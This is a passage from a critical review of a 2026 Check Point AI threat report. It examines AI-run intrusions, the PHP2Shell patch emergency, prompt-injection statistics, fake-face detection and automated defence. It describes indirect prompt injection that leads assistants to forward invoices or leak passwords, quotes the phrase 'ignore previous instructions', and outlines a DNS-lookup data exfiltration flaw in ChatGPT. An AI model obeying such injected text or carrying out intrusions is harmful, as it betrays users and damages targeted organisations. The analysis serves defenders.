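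Anthropic classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The catalogue has no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack by itself, and counting techniques doesn't distinguish the most autonomous campaign in the sample, GTG-1002, from far more ordinary ones. Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 of the catalogued techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts.

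Anthropic's sample includes only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, and one attacker may have several accounts. It leaves out attackers who used other companies' models or no AI.

#### Selected cases from later in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers a more recent period and describes much more autonomous activity. In one theft, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from the cloud systems of over 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so "a majority" means most of a small, unusual group. According to the report, a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins, so even a reliable count of autonomous attacks would be a poor measure of the damage.

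The report also shows that the number of attacks depends heavily on whether one counts attackers, targets or successful break-ins. The hacktivist tracked 42 target organisations and got into at least 14. Another attacker went after about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Together, these two attackers had about 70 targets.

Gambit's August study covers only three attackers, and each used AI differently. One used it to build a scanner that collected 2,975 working keys and passwords from 1,742 machines. Another's attack program, apparently written with AI, queried a DeepSeek model for advice on running a network of hacked machines that mined cryptocurrency. Only the study's first case, a suspected ransomware attacker who used Claude Code in six organisations in late June, clearly fits Check Point's idea of AI as operator. At one victim, the attacker had Claude rank the databases by importance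 and then copy data from the servers, which fits the weak reading of "AI runs attacks".

According to Help Net Security, Gambit linked this attacker to The Gentlemen with medium confidence. The group's chats, which leaked in May, show people carrying out the intrusions themselves. If Gambit is right, at least one affiliate was working differently by the following month, which readers couldn't have learned from the chats. Even good evidence about a group may not cover every member and can go out of date quickly.

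Growth figures alone don't show how common AI-run attacks are. SecurityBrief UK reports that, at the security company CrowdStrike, leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as leads triggered by people. That would be true if leads from people rose from 1,000 to 1,100 and leads from agents rose from four to five. A lead is also only something for an analyst to look into, and may turn out to be harmless.

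### What would establish a rate

These figures show that at least dozens of Claude accounts used AI for lateral movement in a single year, and they suggest that the use of AI inside networks is growing. They aren't enough for even a rough estimate of the share of intrusions that AI runs, and neither are counts of ARTEX installations.

Incident-response companies could produce a far better estimate of how common AI-run attacks are than any available now. They would need to take a random sample of their investigations, sort each one by whether an agent executed commands on the victim's machines, and publish the cases they couldn't decide. If 20 of 200 intrusions involved an agent, 120 did not and 60 were unclear, the true share in the sample could be anywhere from 10% to 40%.

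AI providers could help investigators work out whether an attack was AI-run. An investigator could send a provider the times and text of suspicious commands, and the provider could check whether its model had produced them. This would need cooperation from several providers, including Chinese ones, and would still miss attacks that used self-hosted models. Investigators should also test their own judgement on staged intrusions by people, scripts and agents, without knowing which is which, to learn how often they mistake a fast script for an agent.

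Another method compares two lists of attackers, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose exposed servers lead researchers to 20 attackers who use Claude, Anthropic independently finds 30 through its monitoring, and six appear on both lists. Anthropic has then found 30% of the researchers' attackers. If it finds the same share of all attackers who use Claude, there are about 100. The real total would probably be higher, because an attacker careful enough to avoid one list is more likely to avoid the other.

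## Whether attackers now move faster than repairs

One attacker with a working exploit can try it on every exposed server on the internet, so AI could cut the time defenders have even if few attackers use AI. In its press release, Check Point says that the "vulnerability window has collapsed from days to hours", because AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours. Check Point Research says much the same in the report but gives no measurement for either figure. It links to research in which models wrote working exploits, but that research doesn't measure how soon attackers use them.

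### From disclosure to repair

When the maker of the freight company's booking program announces a flaw and its fix, it helps attackers as well as customers, because anyone can compare the program before and after the update to see what changed. Attackers then try to write an exploit and find servers to use it on. Meanwhile, the freight company has to find out which of its machines run the program, then test and install the update.

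AI shortens some of these steps much more than others.

| Step | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw nobody has reported | A model can search code for flaws | A model can do the same search, and makers of closed software have source code that attackers lack |
| Writing an exploit or a fix | A model can compare two versions of a program and write the exploit, as in Google's exploit_agent case | A model can draft the fix, but the maker has to check that it breaks nothing |
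| Reaching every machine | Ordinary scanning programs already do this quickly | AI can help list the affected machines, but people still approve updates, restart systems and wait for suppliers |

AI helps defenders least in the last step, reviewing and deploying fixes. Check Point Research also says the "real bottleneck" is how fast people can do this.

"Days to hours" could also describe three different times. Check Point's evidence concerns the time until someone has a working exploit. More time may pass before an attacker uses it on a real target, and more again before attackers use it on a mass scale. The freight company is in little danger from an exploit that a researcher keeps private or that a spy uses on one ministry. It is in great danger once criminals try the exploit on every booking site they can find. (An agent's speed after the break-in, as in the database theft Sysdig described,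 is a separate matter.)

### Project Glasswing and the search for flaws

Check Point Research's main example of faster discovery is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and fix flaws in critical software. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it feared misuse. Instead, it gave a small number of trusted organisations access and committed $100 million in usage credits. According to Check Point, the model found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity zero-days in the first month and produced a working exploit on the first attempt in roughly 83% of cases.

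Check Point doesn't say who confirmed the 10,000 flaws or how many the software's makers have fixed. The number fixed matters more to defenders than the number found, because a flaw stays dangerous until the fix is installed. Check Point calls Glasswing an "internal research effort" in one passage but describes outside organisations with access in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes flaws those organisations found.

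The 83% is harder to interpret because Check Point doesn't say what the cases were. If they were the 10,000 new flaws, the model would have written more than 8,000 working exploits in a month. A test on a chosen set of flaws seems more likely, and its score wouldn't show what share of all serious flaws the model can exploit.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Check Point instead emphasizes the number of flaws found. Epoch AI's assessment is more worrying for defenders, because a model that writes exploits better helps attackers after every disclosure, including those of flaws that people found without AI.

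Check Point's account was also slightly out of date by July. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so keeping such models from attackers already depended partly on how well those safeguards worked.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

In October, AI helped find two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026), security researchers reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models. The flaws affected versions back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, so people had missed them for about 14 years.

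The PHP project reserved official identifiers for the flaws on 12 October and released fixes on 21 October, but news of the flaws leaked before the fixes were out. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, collected advice from the day of the leak, including temporary settings that might reduce the risk and a PHP developer's warning that only an update would remove it. In the hours between the leak and the fix, even well-organised companies had no update to install. Some took their websites offline, and Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports that Japanese banks did too.

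#### First attempts

Much of the evidence on what attackers did comes from researchers' decoy servers. Amazon's decoys recorded an attempt to use the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the first suspicious request reached its decoys about 16 hours before the fixes. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) puts the first related activity at 08:36 UTC on 21 October, about five hours before the fixes.

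The three companies' dates for the same event differ by up to four days. Attacks may begin before a company's decoys first record one. A company that adds decoys may therefore measure a shorter patch window from one year to the next even if attackers haven't got faster.

None of these early attempts is known to have worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the start of exploitation to 17 October, but Amazon described what it saw as an attempt, and OffSeq's decoys were too simple for any exploit to succeed. On 22 October, Constantin reported that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, found the flaws harder to exploit than expected.

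#### Working exploits

The first good evidence that attackers had a working exploit came three days after the fixes. On Saturday 24 October, Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity reported that attackers had run commands on decoys, according to Alspach (2026) in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes and notes that Karimi had deliberately set up the decoys in a way that made the attack easier.

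GreyNoise did not see an attempt succeed until 28 October, six and a half days after the fixes. By that evening it had recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes, both from one internet address. That is about one success per 100,000 attempts, but many of the attempts may have used faulty exploits or reached decoys that weren't vulnerable, so the figure doesn't show how often a working exploit succeeds against a vulnerable system.

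Skilled researchers at the security company Trail of Bits did better, and by 25 October they had an exploit, which the company did not publish. Its chief executive, Dan Guido, said the exploit worked on ordinary production servers under load, according to SC Media UK. The company may have needed four days or a few hours, so this case neither confirms nor refutes Check Point's claim about the time to a working exploit.

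Attackers clearly did not exploit the flaws on a mass scale within hours. Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said on 26 October that "the entire industry" had spent barely a week "throwing their token budgets at PHP2Shell". Asked whether anyone could yet exploit the flaws reliably on servers in general, Knott answered "a firm 'No.'" AI let many people try, but most of them still failed on a difficult flaw.

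#### Break-ins on real servers

On 23 October, Unit 42 linked an attack on a European government agency to the PHP flaws. It withdrew the statement two days later because it could not confirm how the attackers had got in. As of 26 October, SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation using these flaws.

One had taken place the day before. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes findings that the Israeli security company Dream published that week. An attacker with suspected links to China found about 19,000 firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. About 5,000 of them revealed their software version. The attacker narrowed these to 240 in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version of PHP, then had a program attack them one after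 another. It took full control of 25, about one in ten. Three were in a network affiliated with the US government, where the attacker then stole login details.

Dream's evidence that AI played a part is Claude Code on the attacker's infrastructure, a scanning platform connected to DeepSeek and Kimi models, and the uniform style of nearly 40 scripts. This suggests AI helped the attacker prepare, but a conventional program carried out the break-ins, as in the Bissa Scanner campaign. Still, the attacker had a working custom exploit for one maker's firewall four days after the fixes came out, and a model's help may be part of the reason.

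The firewalls also show why repairs can be slow. They ran PHP 8.0.30, but the PHP project released fixes only for versions 8.2 to 8.5. OffSeq lists fixes that others had adapted for version 8.0, but a company usually can't replace the PHP inside a firewall and has to wait for the firewall's maker to update it. On 26 October, Cisco was still investigating which of its products contained the flaws, and Oracle was still adding to its list.

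By 28 October, at least one attacker had broken into real servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The emergency response may have helped, since some likely targets had gone offline or installed the update. But Arghire reports that many servers run outdated versions of PHP, so attackers still had targets, and the difficulty of the exploit probably better explains the lack of mass exploitation. More than a month later, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to these and other flaws found with AI.

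### Three days and 12 hours

Check Point supports its claim by citing the shorter deadlines that governments have set in response. These deadlines show that officials are worried about the patch window, but they don't measure it.

The US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04 on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) wrote that AI "may further narrow" the time between a fix and its exploitation, which is more cautious than Check Point's "collapsed". The directive sets deadlines of three to 60 days for most flaws, according to Inside Privacy. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that the three-day deadline covers flaws that meet four conditions:

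- The affected system is exposed to the internet.
- Attackers are already exploiting the flaw.
- They can automate the attack.
- A successful attack gives them full control.

Check Point Research says agencies must fix such flaws "within three days of disclosure". That can't generally be right, because attackers may not start exploiting a flaw until long after its disclosure. The PHP flaws became public on 21 October. According to Alspach, CISA added them to its catalogue of exploited flaws on Monday 26 October and gave agencies until that Thursday to fix them. That deadline was three days after the listing but eight days after disclosure.

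The three-day deadline applies to federal civilian agencies but not directly to their contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Agencies have 180 days to comply, until 7 December 2026, so the new deadlines were not yet fully in effect when Check Point cited them. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, chose the same date to make matching rules mandatory.

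The directive also lets agencies put off less urgent work. According to Paubox, an email security company, only 1% of flaws at one large agency that CISA analysed fell under the three-day deadline, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade. Varying the deadlines is more realistic than asking agencies to fix everything in three days.

The 12-hour figure comes from *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026), which India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, published on 25 May. CERT-In says organisations should fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems within 12 hours of learning about them, where "feasible", according to The Hacker News (2026). Its stated reason is that AI cuts the time attackers need to find and exploit weaknesses.

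The deadline applies only where feasible, which leaves organisations a good deal of room, although The Hacker News describes it as a requirement. Check Point Research writes in the report that CERT-In was "advising" organisations, which is more accurate than the press release, where Check Point says authorities shortened "mandated remediation timelines to as little as 12 hours". In the press release, Check Point seems to have combined the binding American directive with the 12-hour figure from the Indian guidance.

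### How long repairs take

Most organisations are far from meeting either deadline. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. That was down from 38% the year before, according to Tenable, which takes the figures from Verizon's breach report. Paubox gives the median time for a full fix as 43 days, also worse than the year before. A full fix presumably includes every affected machine, so many organisations will have protected their most exposed servers sooner.

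With repairs this slow, a faster exploit makes less difference than Check Point's claim suggests. If attackers start using a flaw three days after its disclosure, a company that needs 43 days to install the fix is exposed for 40 days. If they start after three hours, it is exposed for almost 43 days, about 7% longer. A company that installs the fix in two days is safe in the first case but exposed for nearly two days in the second.

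Attackers were already faster than most repairs in 2025, before Mythos existed. If the time needed to write an exploit fell from days to hours, that would most hurt the best-prepared defenders, who used to finish repairs in time. The freight company in the example had left a fix uninstalled for several days, so an attacker could have broken in without an exploit written within hours.

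## The report's figures on prompt injection, forged identity and leaked data

Check Point's other three chapters of findings cover dangers that would remain even if the freight company installed every fix on the day it came out. An employee could paste a customer list into a chatbot, a manager could hire someone whose face and documents are fake, or an AI assistant could obey an instruction hidden in a supplier's email. None of these requires AI to run an intrusion, so the figures could be right even if Check Point's main claim were wrong, and they aren't evidence for it.

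### Instructions hidden in what an AI reads

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one continuous text, with no reliable boundary between them. If the freight company's assistant summarises an email that says to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address, the model may treat that instruction as part of its task. This is indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides hostile instructions in content an AI system reads. In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system.

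The damage depends on what the assistant can do. One that only writes summaries might produce a false summary, but one that can send email might send the invoices. Check Point Research considers AI-powered browsers most at risk, because they act inside accounts the user has already logged into. In a controlled test it cites, a single malicious calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser reveal a user's saved passwords.

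Check Point's main figure comes from its own products, whose detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of everything observed. Detections of short ones stayed about the same. Check Point reasons that long inputs tend to contain web pages, documents and the output of other tools, where attackers hide indirect injections.

Length is only indirect evidence, though, because it doesn't show where the text came from. A person can paste several pages of text designed to defeat a model's safety rules into a chatbot, which is a long but direct attack. A long harmless document also gives a detector more chances to raise a false alarm. And if the 1% is a share of all inputs, it would rise as customers gave their agents more long documents, even if the proportion of hostile ones stayed the same. Check Point reports that inputs grew longer as companies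 adopted agents. It doesn't define "long" or explain what the "median detection rate" in its chart is a median of. Counts of detections by source (typed by a user, or found in an email or web page) would be much better evidence.

#### The study of 1.2 billion web addresses

Check Point also cites *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), a study of injections on the public web. The researchers searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for nearly 4,000 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to exclude false positives, such as articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in a million.

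Check Point says a study found roughly 15,300 prompt injections in 1.2 billion addresses. But 3,312 of those came from targeted searches of two other databases, so the total can't be used to work out how common injections are. The mistake is understandable, because the study's abstract also combines the figures.

Only 13 injections in the full collection tried to extract secrets. Another 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by telling them to produce junk such as random numbers. A further 4,093 tried to stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, and 3,096 tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a certain word in its reply. Website operators had put about 80% of the Common Crawl injections on their own sites. Check Point mentions that marketers, publishers and site owners are behind many injections, and it separately cites ten confirmed cases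 aimed at fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys.

The study gives little support to Check Point's statement that these attacks moved "from proof-of-concept to routine use over the past year". Of the affected pages with an archived copy from October 2024, 66% already contained an injection. This doesn't show how the total changed, because the sample leaves out injections that site owners removed before October 2025. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's finding that malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That is much slower than Check Point's fivefold rise, but Google counted what was on the web and Check Point counted what reached its customers' AI systems.

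Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow injected instructions. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injections in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, at 8%, probably because plain text lacks the page's formatting code, which can show that a passage was hidden. In six trials, a model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it.

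Both results could understate the danger. A search for known phrases misses new wording, and a hostile site can show its instructions only to AI visitors. The trials tested summaries, but an attacker could gain far more from one success against an agent that can send email or use passwords.

According to the same chapter, Check Point's researchers examined about 46,500 published code packages and found that 428 accidentally included a settings file from Claude Code. About one in 13 of those files contained working login credentials, which makes roughly 33 packages, or 0.07% of those examined.

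### Whether training helps people spot fake faces

Check Point Research writes that "even people trained to spot fake faces" recognised only about 41% of AI-generated faces, while ordinary viewers recognised about 30%. It calls the first group "trained super-recognizers". Super-recognisers are people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces without any special training.

The report links these figures to a paper in the *British Journal of Psychology* by researchers at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) and the Australian National University. UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) describes an online test of 36 super-recognisers and 89 other people. Dolan's *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (2026) reports that the participants judged 200 images, half of them real. Neither article mentions any training. The super-recognisers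 were right 57.3% of the time and the others 50.7%.

Check Point's figures match a different study, *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), which tested super-recognisers and ordinary participants with and without training. Super-recognisers scored 41% without training and 64% with it. Check Point probably took its numbers from this study, linked to the wrong paper and described the untrained group as trained.

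The training took about five minutes. Participants saw six AI-generated faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then judged up to 20 practice faces and learned after each one whether they were right.

The 41% is also easy to misread, because it covers only the AI-generated faces. Someone who called 41% of all faces fake at random would catch 41% of the AI-generated ones without being able to tell them apart from real ones. The researchers therefore used a measure called d′ (d-prime):

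d′ = z(share of AI faces called fake) − z(share of real faces called fake)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A score of zero means that people could not tell real faces from AI-generated ones, and a negative score means that they called real faces fake more often than they called AI-generated faces fake.

| Group | AI faces called fake | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 |
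| Ordinary participants, untrained (two groups) | 30% and 31% | −0.47 and −0.49 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 |
| Ordinary participants, trained | 51% | −0.07 |

Without training, the super-recognisers in the study by Gray and colleagues couldn't reliably tell real faces from fake ones, and ordinary people did worse than chance. Training brought ordinary people up to chance and super-recognisers clearly above it.

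Even the best group, trained super-recognisers, would be of limited use to an employer, because their scores imply that they called roughly a third of real faces fake. If one job applicant in 100 used an AI-generated photo, a trained super-recogniser would catch that applicant about two times in three but would also suspect more than 30 genuine applicants. Check Point's advice not to accept a face as proof of identity is therefore sound. Its error still matters because it makes training look useless, when five minutes of training helped considerably.

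That benefit may not last. The training taught people to look for visible flaws, which newer generators produce less often. The UNSW study excluded images with obvious flaws before its test. UNSW suggests that people can't easily learn to spot AI faces, though its experiment did not test training. Results also depend on how the faces were made. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used a different type of image generator, participants judged real faces to be real more often than they did AI-generated ones.

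These experiments used still photographs of faces. For forged voices, documents and live video, Check Point relies on criminal cases and on products such as ATHR, the telephone fraud service. The cases show that criminals use such forgeries, but the large figures in them don't measure how well the forgeries work. The creator of OnlyFake pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents, but it is unclear how many got past a bank's checks. European police broke up a fraud network that had laundered over €700 million and used deepfake videos in its advertising. That sum covers the whole network, so it doesn't show how much the videos contributed.

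### How much sensitive data employees send to AI services

Check Point's third set of figures covers prompts that employees send to AI services. The share it classes as high-risk rose from 2% to 4% in the eight months from October 2025 to May 2026. Check Point Research also says the change happened "in a year", and Check Point calls it "year-on-year" in its press release, but a year-on-year figure would compare May 2026 with May 2025.

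The wrong period makes the increase look slower than it was. Check Point's 2025 edition put the share at one prompt in 80, or 1.25%. TechIntelPro's *Check Point 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the company's broader security report from January, gives one in 41 over three months, or 2.4%. If Check Point counted the same way each time, the share roughly tripled between the 2025 edition and May 2026. But it may have changed its definition, its detection software or its mix of customers.

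If Check Point rounded to whole percentages, the size of the increase from "2% to 4%" is also uncertain. The rate could have risen by less than half, from 2.4% to 3.5%, or nearly tripled, from 1.5% to 4.4%. The report also says that the rate stabilised in the later months.

The most misleading figure in the coverage is "1 in 17". It is the share of AI prompts in business services that carried a serious risk of exposing data (5.91%), the highest rate of the industries listed. Mousicos reported it on Tech.co as the rate for AI prompts in general. The overall average for January to May 2026 was 3.45%, or about one in 29, and the rate for information technology companies was 0.65%, or one in 153. Check Point Research gives the figure correctly in its web summary, but Check Point's *The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape* (2026) has the same error in the heading "1 in 17 AI Prompts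 Carry Serious Data Exposure Risk".

#### What counts as high risk

Check Point defines high-risk prompts as those that include sensitive corporate, personal or regulated data shared with outside AI services. It gives no examples or thresholds, so one customer's phone number and the freight company's entire customer list might each count as one high-risk prompt. It also doesn't explain how it classifies prompts or how often it misclassifies them. Because it doesn't report the number of customers, users or prompts, readers can't tell whether the differences between industries are reliable.

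The definition also complicates the comparison between regions. Europe had the highest rate, at 3.95%, and Asia-Pacific the lowest, at 2.88%. Check Point concludes that regulation alone isn't enough to prevent risky use of AI. That may be true, but Europe's rate might have been higher without regulation. If the classification follows local law, strict privacy rules could also raise the measured rate, because more kinds of data would count as regulated.

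Each month, 87–93% of organisations had at least one high-risk prompt. This is unsurprising, because the average user sent 70 prompts in May, apparently a monthly count. If each prompt independently has a 3.45% chance of being high-risk, the chance of at least one in 70 is 1 − 0.9655⁷⁰, or about 91%. Even an organisation with a single average user would therefore probably be counted. The figure shows that the problem is widespread, but it can't be used to tell a careful company from a careless one.

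A high-risk prompt also doesn't always lead to a leak. If the freight company has a contract with an AI provider that keeps its data confidential, the customer list may never reach anyone else. But Check Point describes ways that such data could get out. One chat app exposed about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. Check Point's researchers also found a flaw in ChatGPT that could let an attacker use prompt injection to steal data. ChatGPT runs code in a closed environment without normal internet access, but the environment could still look up the addresses of websites. A malicious instruction planted in a conversation could make ChatGPT hide pieces of the user's data in those lookups, which would send them to the attacker. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and Check Point reports no sign that anyone had exploited it.

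In its chapter on products, Check Point connects these leaks to its main claim, writing that information the attacker already had made "every targeted attack in this report" more precise and that much of it had left organisations through employees' AI tools. The cases of live intrusion don't support this. The attacker in the Mexican breach had Claude search logs and configuration files for passwords, Bissa Scanner took them from servers it had broken into, and the FortiGate attacker guessed them. A leaked employee prompt could help an attacker, but none of the published accounts of the five intrusions traces the attacker's information to one.

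## What the report asks of defenders

The product chapter has three headings, and under each one Check Point Research describes a danger and then names what Check Point sells to counter it. For example, it claims that leaked prompts helped attackers, then presents a product that inspects what employees type into AI services.

| Heading | Aim | Products named | Advice elsewhere in the report that needs no purchase |
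|---|---|---|---|
| Security for AI | Protect the AI systems the organisation depends on | AI Agent Security, AI Red Teaming, WAF, AI Factory Security, Exposure Management | Find out which AI systems, agents and suppliers the organisation relies on, and include them in its risk assessment |
| Security by AI | Match the speed of attackers who use AI | ThreatCloud AI, Frontier AI Models Readiness Program | Retest security controls; review how the organisation repairs flaws |
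| Security with AI | Govern employees' use of AI | Workforce AI Security, Exposure Management | Set clear policies and train employees |

The product chapter is six pages long, more than three times the length of the passage on live intrusions. Streefland then gives recommendations for security chiefs, naming no individual product but promising success with "the suggested Check Point products".

The advice that doesn't require buying anything is sound but lacks detail. Streefland tells security chiefs to check whether their defences can handle AI-run attacks, but doesn't explain how. The recommendations don't mention multi-factor authentication, network segmentation or password changes. The freight company could usefully test its defences by having an authorised tester run an AI agent against its network, then recording how far the agent got and how long staff took to notice.

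The report's best free advice, in the chapter on forged identity, is to confirm requests through a separate, trusted channel. Suppose the freight company's finance manager gets a video call in which the director asks for an urgent payment. The manager hangs up and calls the director's usual number. This works however good the forgery is, because nobody has to recognise a fake face. It fails if the attacker also controls the second channel. A manager who calls the number given in a suspicious message may reach one of ATHR's voice agents, and one who emails for confirmation may get a reply from a buyer of EvilTokens who is already in the director's mailbox.

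Check Point's chief of staff, Gil Messing, later gave advice that depends much less on products. In an interview reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Software company chief warns threat of AI cyber warfare already here* on 2 September, Messing recommended regular software updates, more trained staff and government regulation of AI models, and said these would deal with "most of the problem".

### Which ordinary measures would have worked

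Investigators described three intrusions in enough detail to judge what ordinary security measures could have done. These judgements are hypothetical, except where an attacker tried to get past a measure and failed.

| Measure | Mexican breach | FortiGate campaign | Database theft described by Sysdig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing fixes promptly | Probably useful where the attacker exploited a mail server; no help against exposed passwords | No help against guessed passwords, but it stopped several later exploits | Would have stopped the break-in |
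| A second login check | Would have made stolen staff passwords less useful | Would have stopped the known method of break-in | No help against stolen cloud keys; might have blocked the gateway login |
| Closing off and separating systems | Kept the agent on the first machine at some targets | Hiding the administrators' login pages from the internet would have stopped the break-ins | Closing marimo's command terminal to the internet would have stopped the break-in |
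| Changing passwords and keys | Limited help, because the agent found current passwords on the victims' machines | Replacing weak and reused passwords would have stopped the break-ins | Useful only within about an hour of the theft |
| Monitoring | A good chance of detection over seven weeks | Could have revealed odd logins and the copying of account data | Could have raised an alarm an hour before the attacker used the stolen keys |

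The FortiGate campaign is the strongest case for ordinary security measures, though installing every patch would not have kept this attacker out, because the break-ins didn't exploit a software flaw. AWS also recommends isolating backup servers from the rest of the network and keeping copies that even an administrator can't change. These measures would let a victim recover from ransomware, though they wouldn't prevent a break-in.

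In the database theft, updating marimo would have prevented the attack. Changing keys every 90 days would probably have made no difference, since the attacker used a stolen key about an hour after finding it. The network was partly separated, with administrators reaching the internal database through a gateway machine, but the attacker had stolen the gateway's login key. Tighter limits on the cloud key would have helped more. If the cloud key had not allowed access to the gateway's login key, the attacker would have needed another route to the database.

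The Mexican breach is the hardest to judge because the agencies' defences differed and little about them is public. SOCRadar's summary of Gambit's findings mentions plain-text passwords at one agency and an exploited mail server at another. At the Monterrey water utility, a single password on the industrial gateway withstood Claude's automated attack. Dragos nonetheless argues that firewalls, network separation, password changes and software fixes are necessary but will become less effective alone as models improve, so organisations must also be able to detect intruders. Dragos sells monitoring, but the breach supports its argument because the attacker was inside the utility's office network before trying the gateway, and the gateway's password could not have revealed that.

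AWS and Clark both recommend monitoring for what an attacker is trying to do, such as reading stored passwords or copying a database. AWS says that lists of known attack traces were of limited use in the FortiGate campaign because the attacker used the same free tools as legitimate security testers. Clark says that agents can compose different commands for every victim and so leave no fixed pattern.

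In the database theft, the attacker sent 12 cloud requests in 22 seconds from 11 internet addresses. An alarm that counts requests per address would have counted only one or two from each and not gone off, while one that counts addresses per key would have counted 11 for a single key.

### Blocking without waiting for a person

Check Point says ThreatCloud AI detects and blocks attacks "without waiting for a human in the loop". The argument for this is that agents finish before security teams can respond, a point Mousicos attributes to Check Point's Adam Ely.

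The database theft supports Ely's argument for part of the attack. The attacker fetched the gateway's login key 21 seconds after first using the stolen cloud key. No analyst could reliably read an alert, judge it and cancel the cloud key in that time, so an alert about the cloud key would have needed an automatic response. But the attacker had started collecting passwords an hour earlier, so an alert about the break-in would have given a person time to act. Earlier detection can therefore reduce the need for the faster response that Check Point wants to sell.

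Spam filters and antivirus programs have long blocked emails and files automatically, and few people object, because a wrongly blocked email is easy to recover. But disconnecting the freight company's booking system by mistake would stop its business.

Even a small error rate can disrupt a lot of legitimate work. If the freight company's system checked 200,000 actions a day and wrongly blocked one in 1,000, it would interrupt legitimate work 200 times a day. If a real attack came once a month and the system always caught it, only about one block in 6,000 would stop an attacker. Staff would soon ask for exceptions, which attackers could then use. An attacker who learned what triggers a block could also fake the signs of an attack and make the company shut down its own systems.

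Security software can do great damage when it fails on many machines at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The software had deep access to each machine, and the update reached customers before anyone noticed the fault. The crashes did not happen because the software mistook a customer for an attacker.

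#### Agents with wide powers

A defensive agent that can change settings, close accounts and disconnect machines is riskier than a filter that blocks files. In its chapter on attacks against AI, Check Point Research warns about agents that hold "excessive privileges" and act with little human review. The same warning applies to agents that work for a security team.

Such an agent has to read material that attackers can write, including emails, file names and records of web requests, so indirect prompt injection could make it ignore an alert or unblock an address. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed hidden instructions only 1.6% of the time. But an attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent 1.6% chance of working, 50 attempts would give about a 55% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.984⁵⁰). The models in those trials were summarizing web pages,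 so the rate for a defensive agent could be much higher or lower.

Agents can also cause harm without being tricked. A defender's agent could cut off a firewall by mistake, as Claude Code did while working for the attacker at the Australian energy utility.

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Check Point's product chapter gives no figures for missed attacks, false alarms or response times, and the intrusions it cites don't provide them either. A buyer could get some evidence by running a product for a month in a mode that records what it would have blocked, then counting the false alarms. The buyer would still need to stage an attack to find out what the product misses.

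The sensible compromise is to automate actions that are quick, narrow and easy to undo. The freight company could let software suspend a single cloud key for 15 minutes when requests arrive from many addresses, while a person decides what to do next. A false alarm would then stop one program briefly. Deleting accounts or changing the main firewall would still need a person's approval.

Ely also recommends that companies put protection around their own AI applications while the applications run, so that they don't have to rebuild their security whenever the model changes. This is reasonable, since companies change models often. Lakera, the business Check Point bought, also sells this kind of protection. Limiting what an application can do, such as whether it can send email, is a cheaper first step.

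### What public agencies advise

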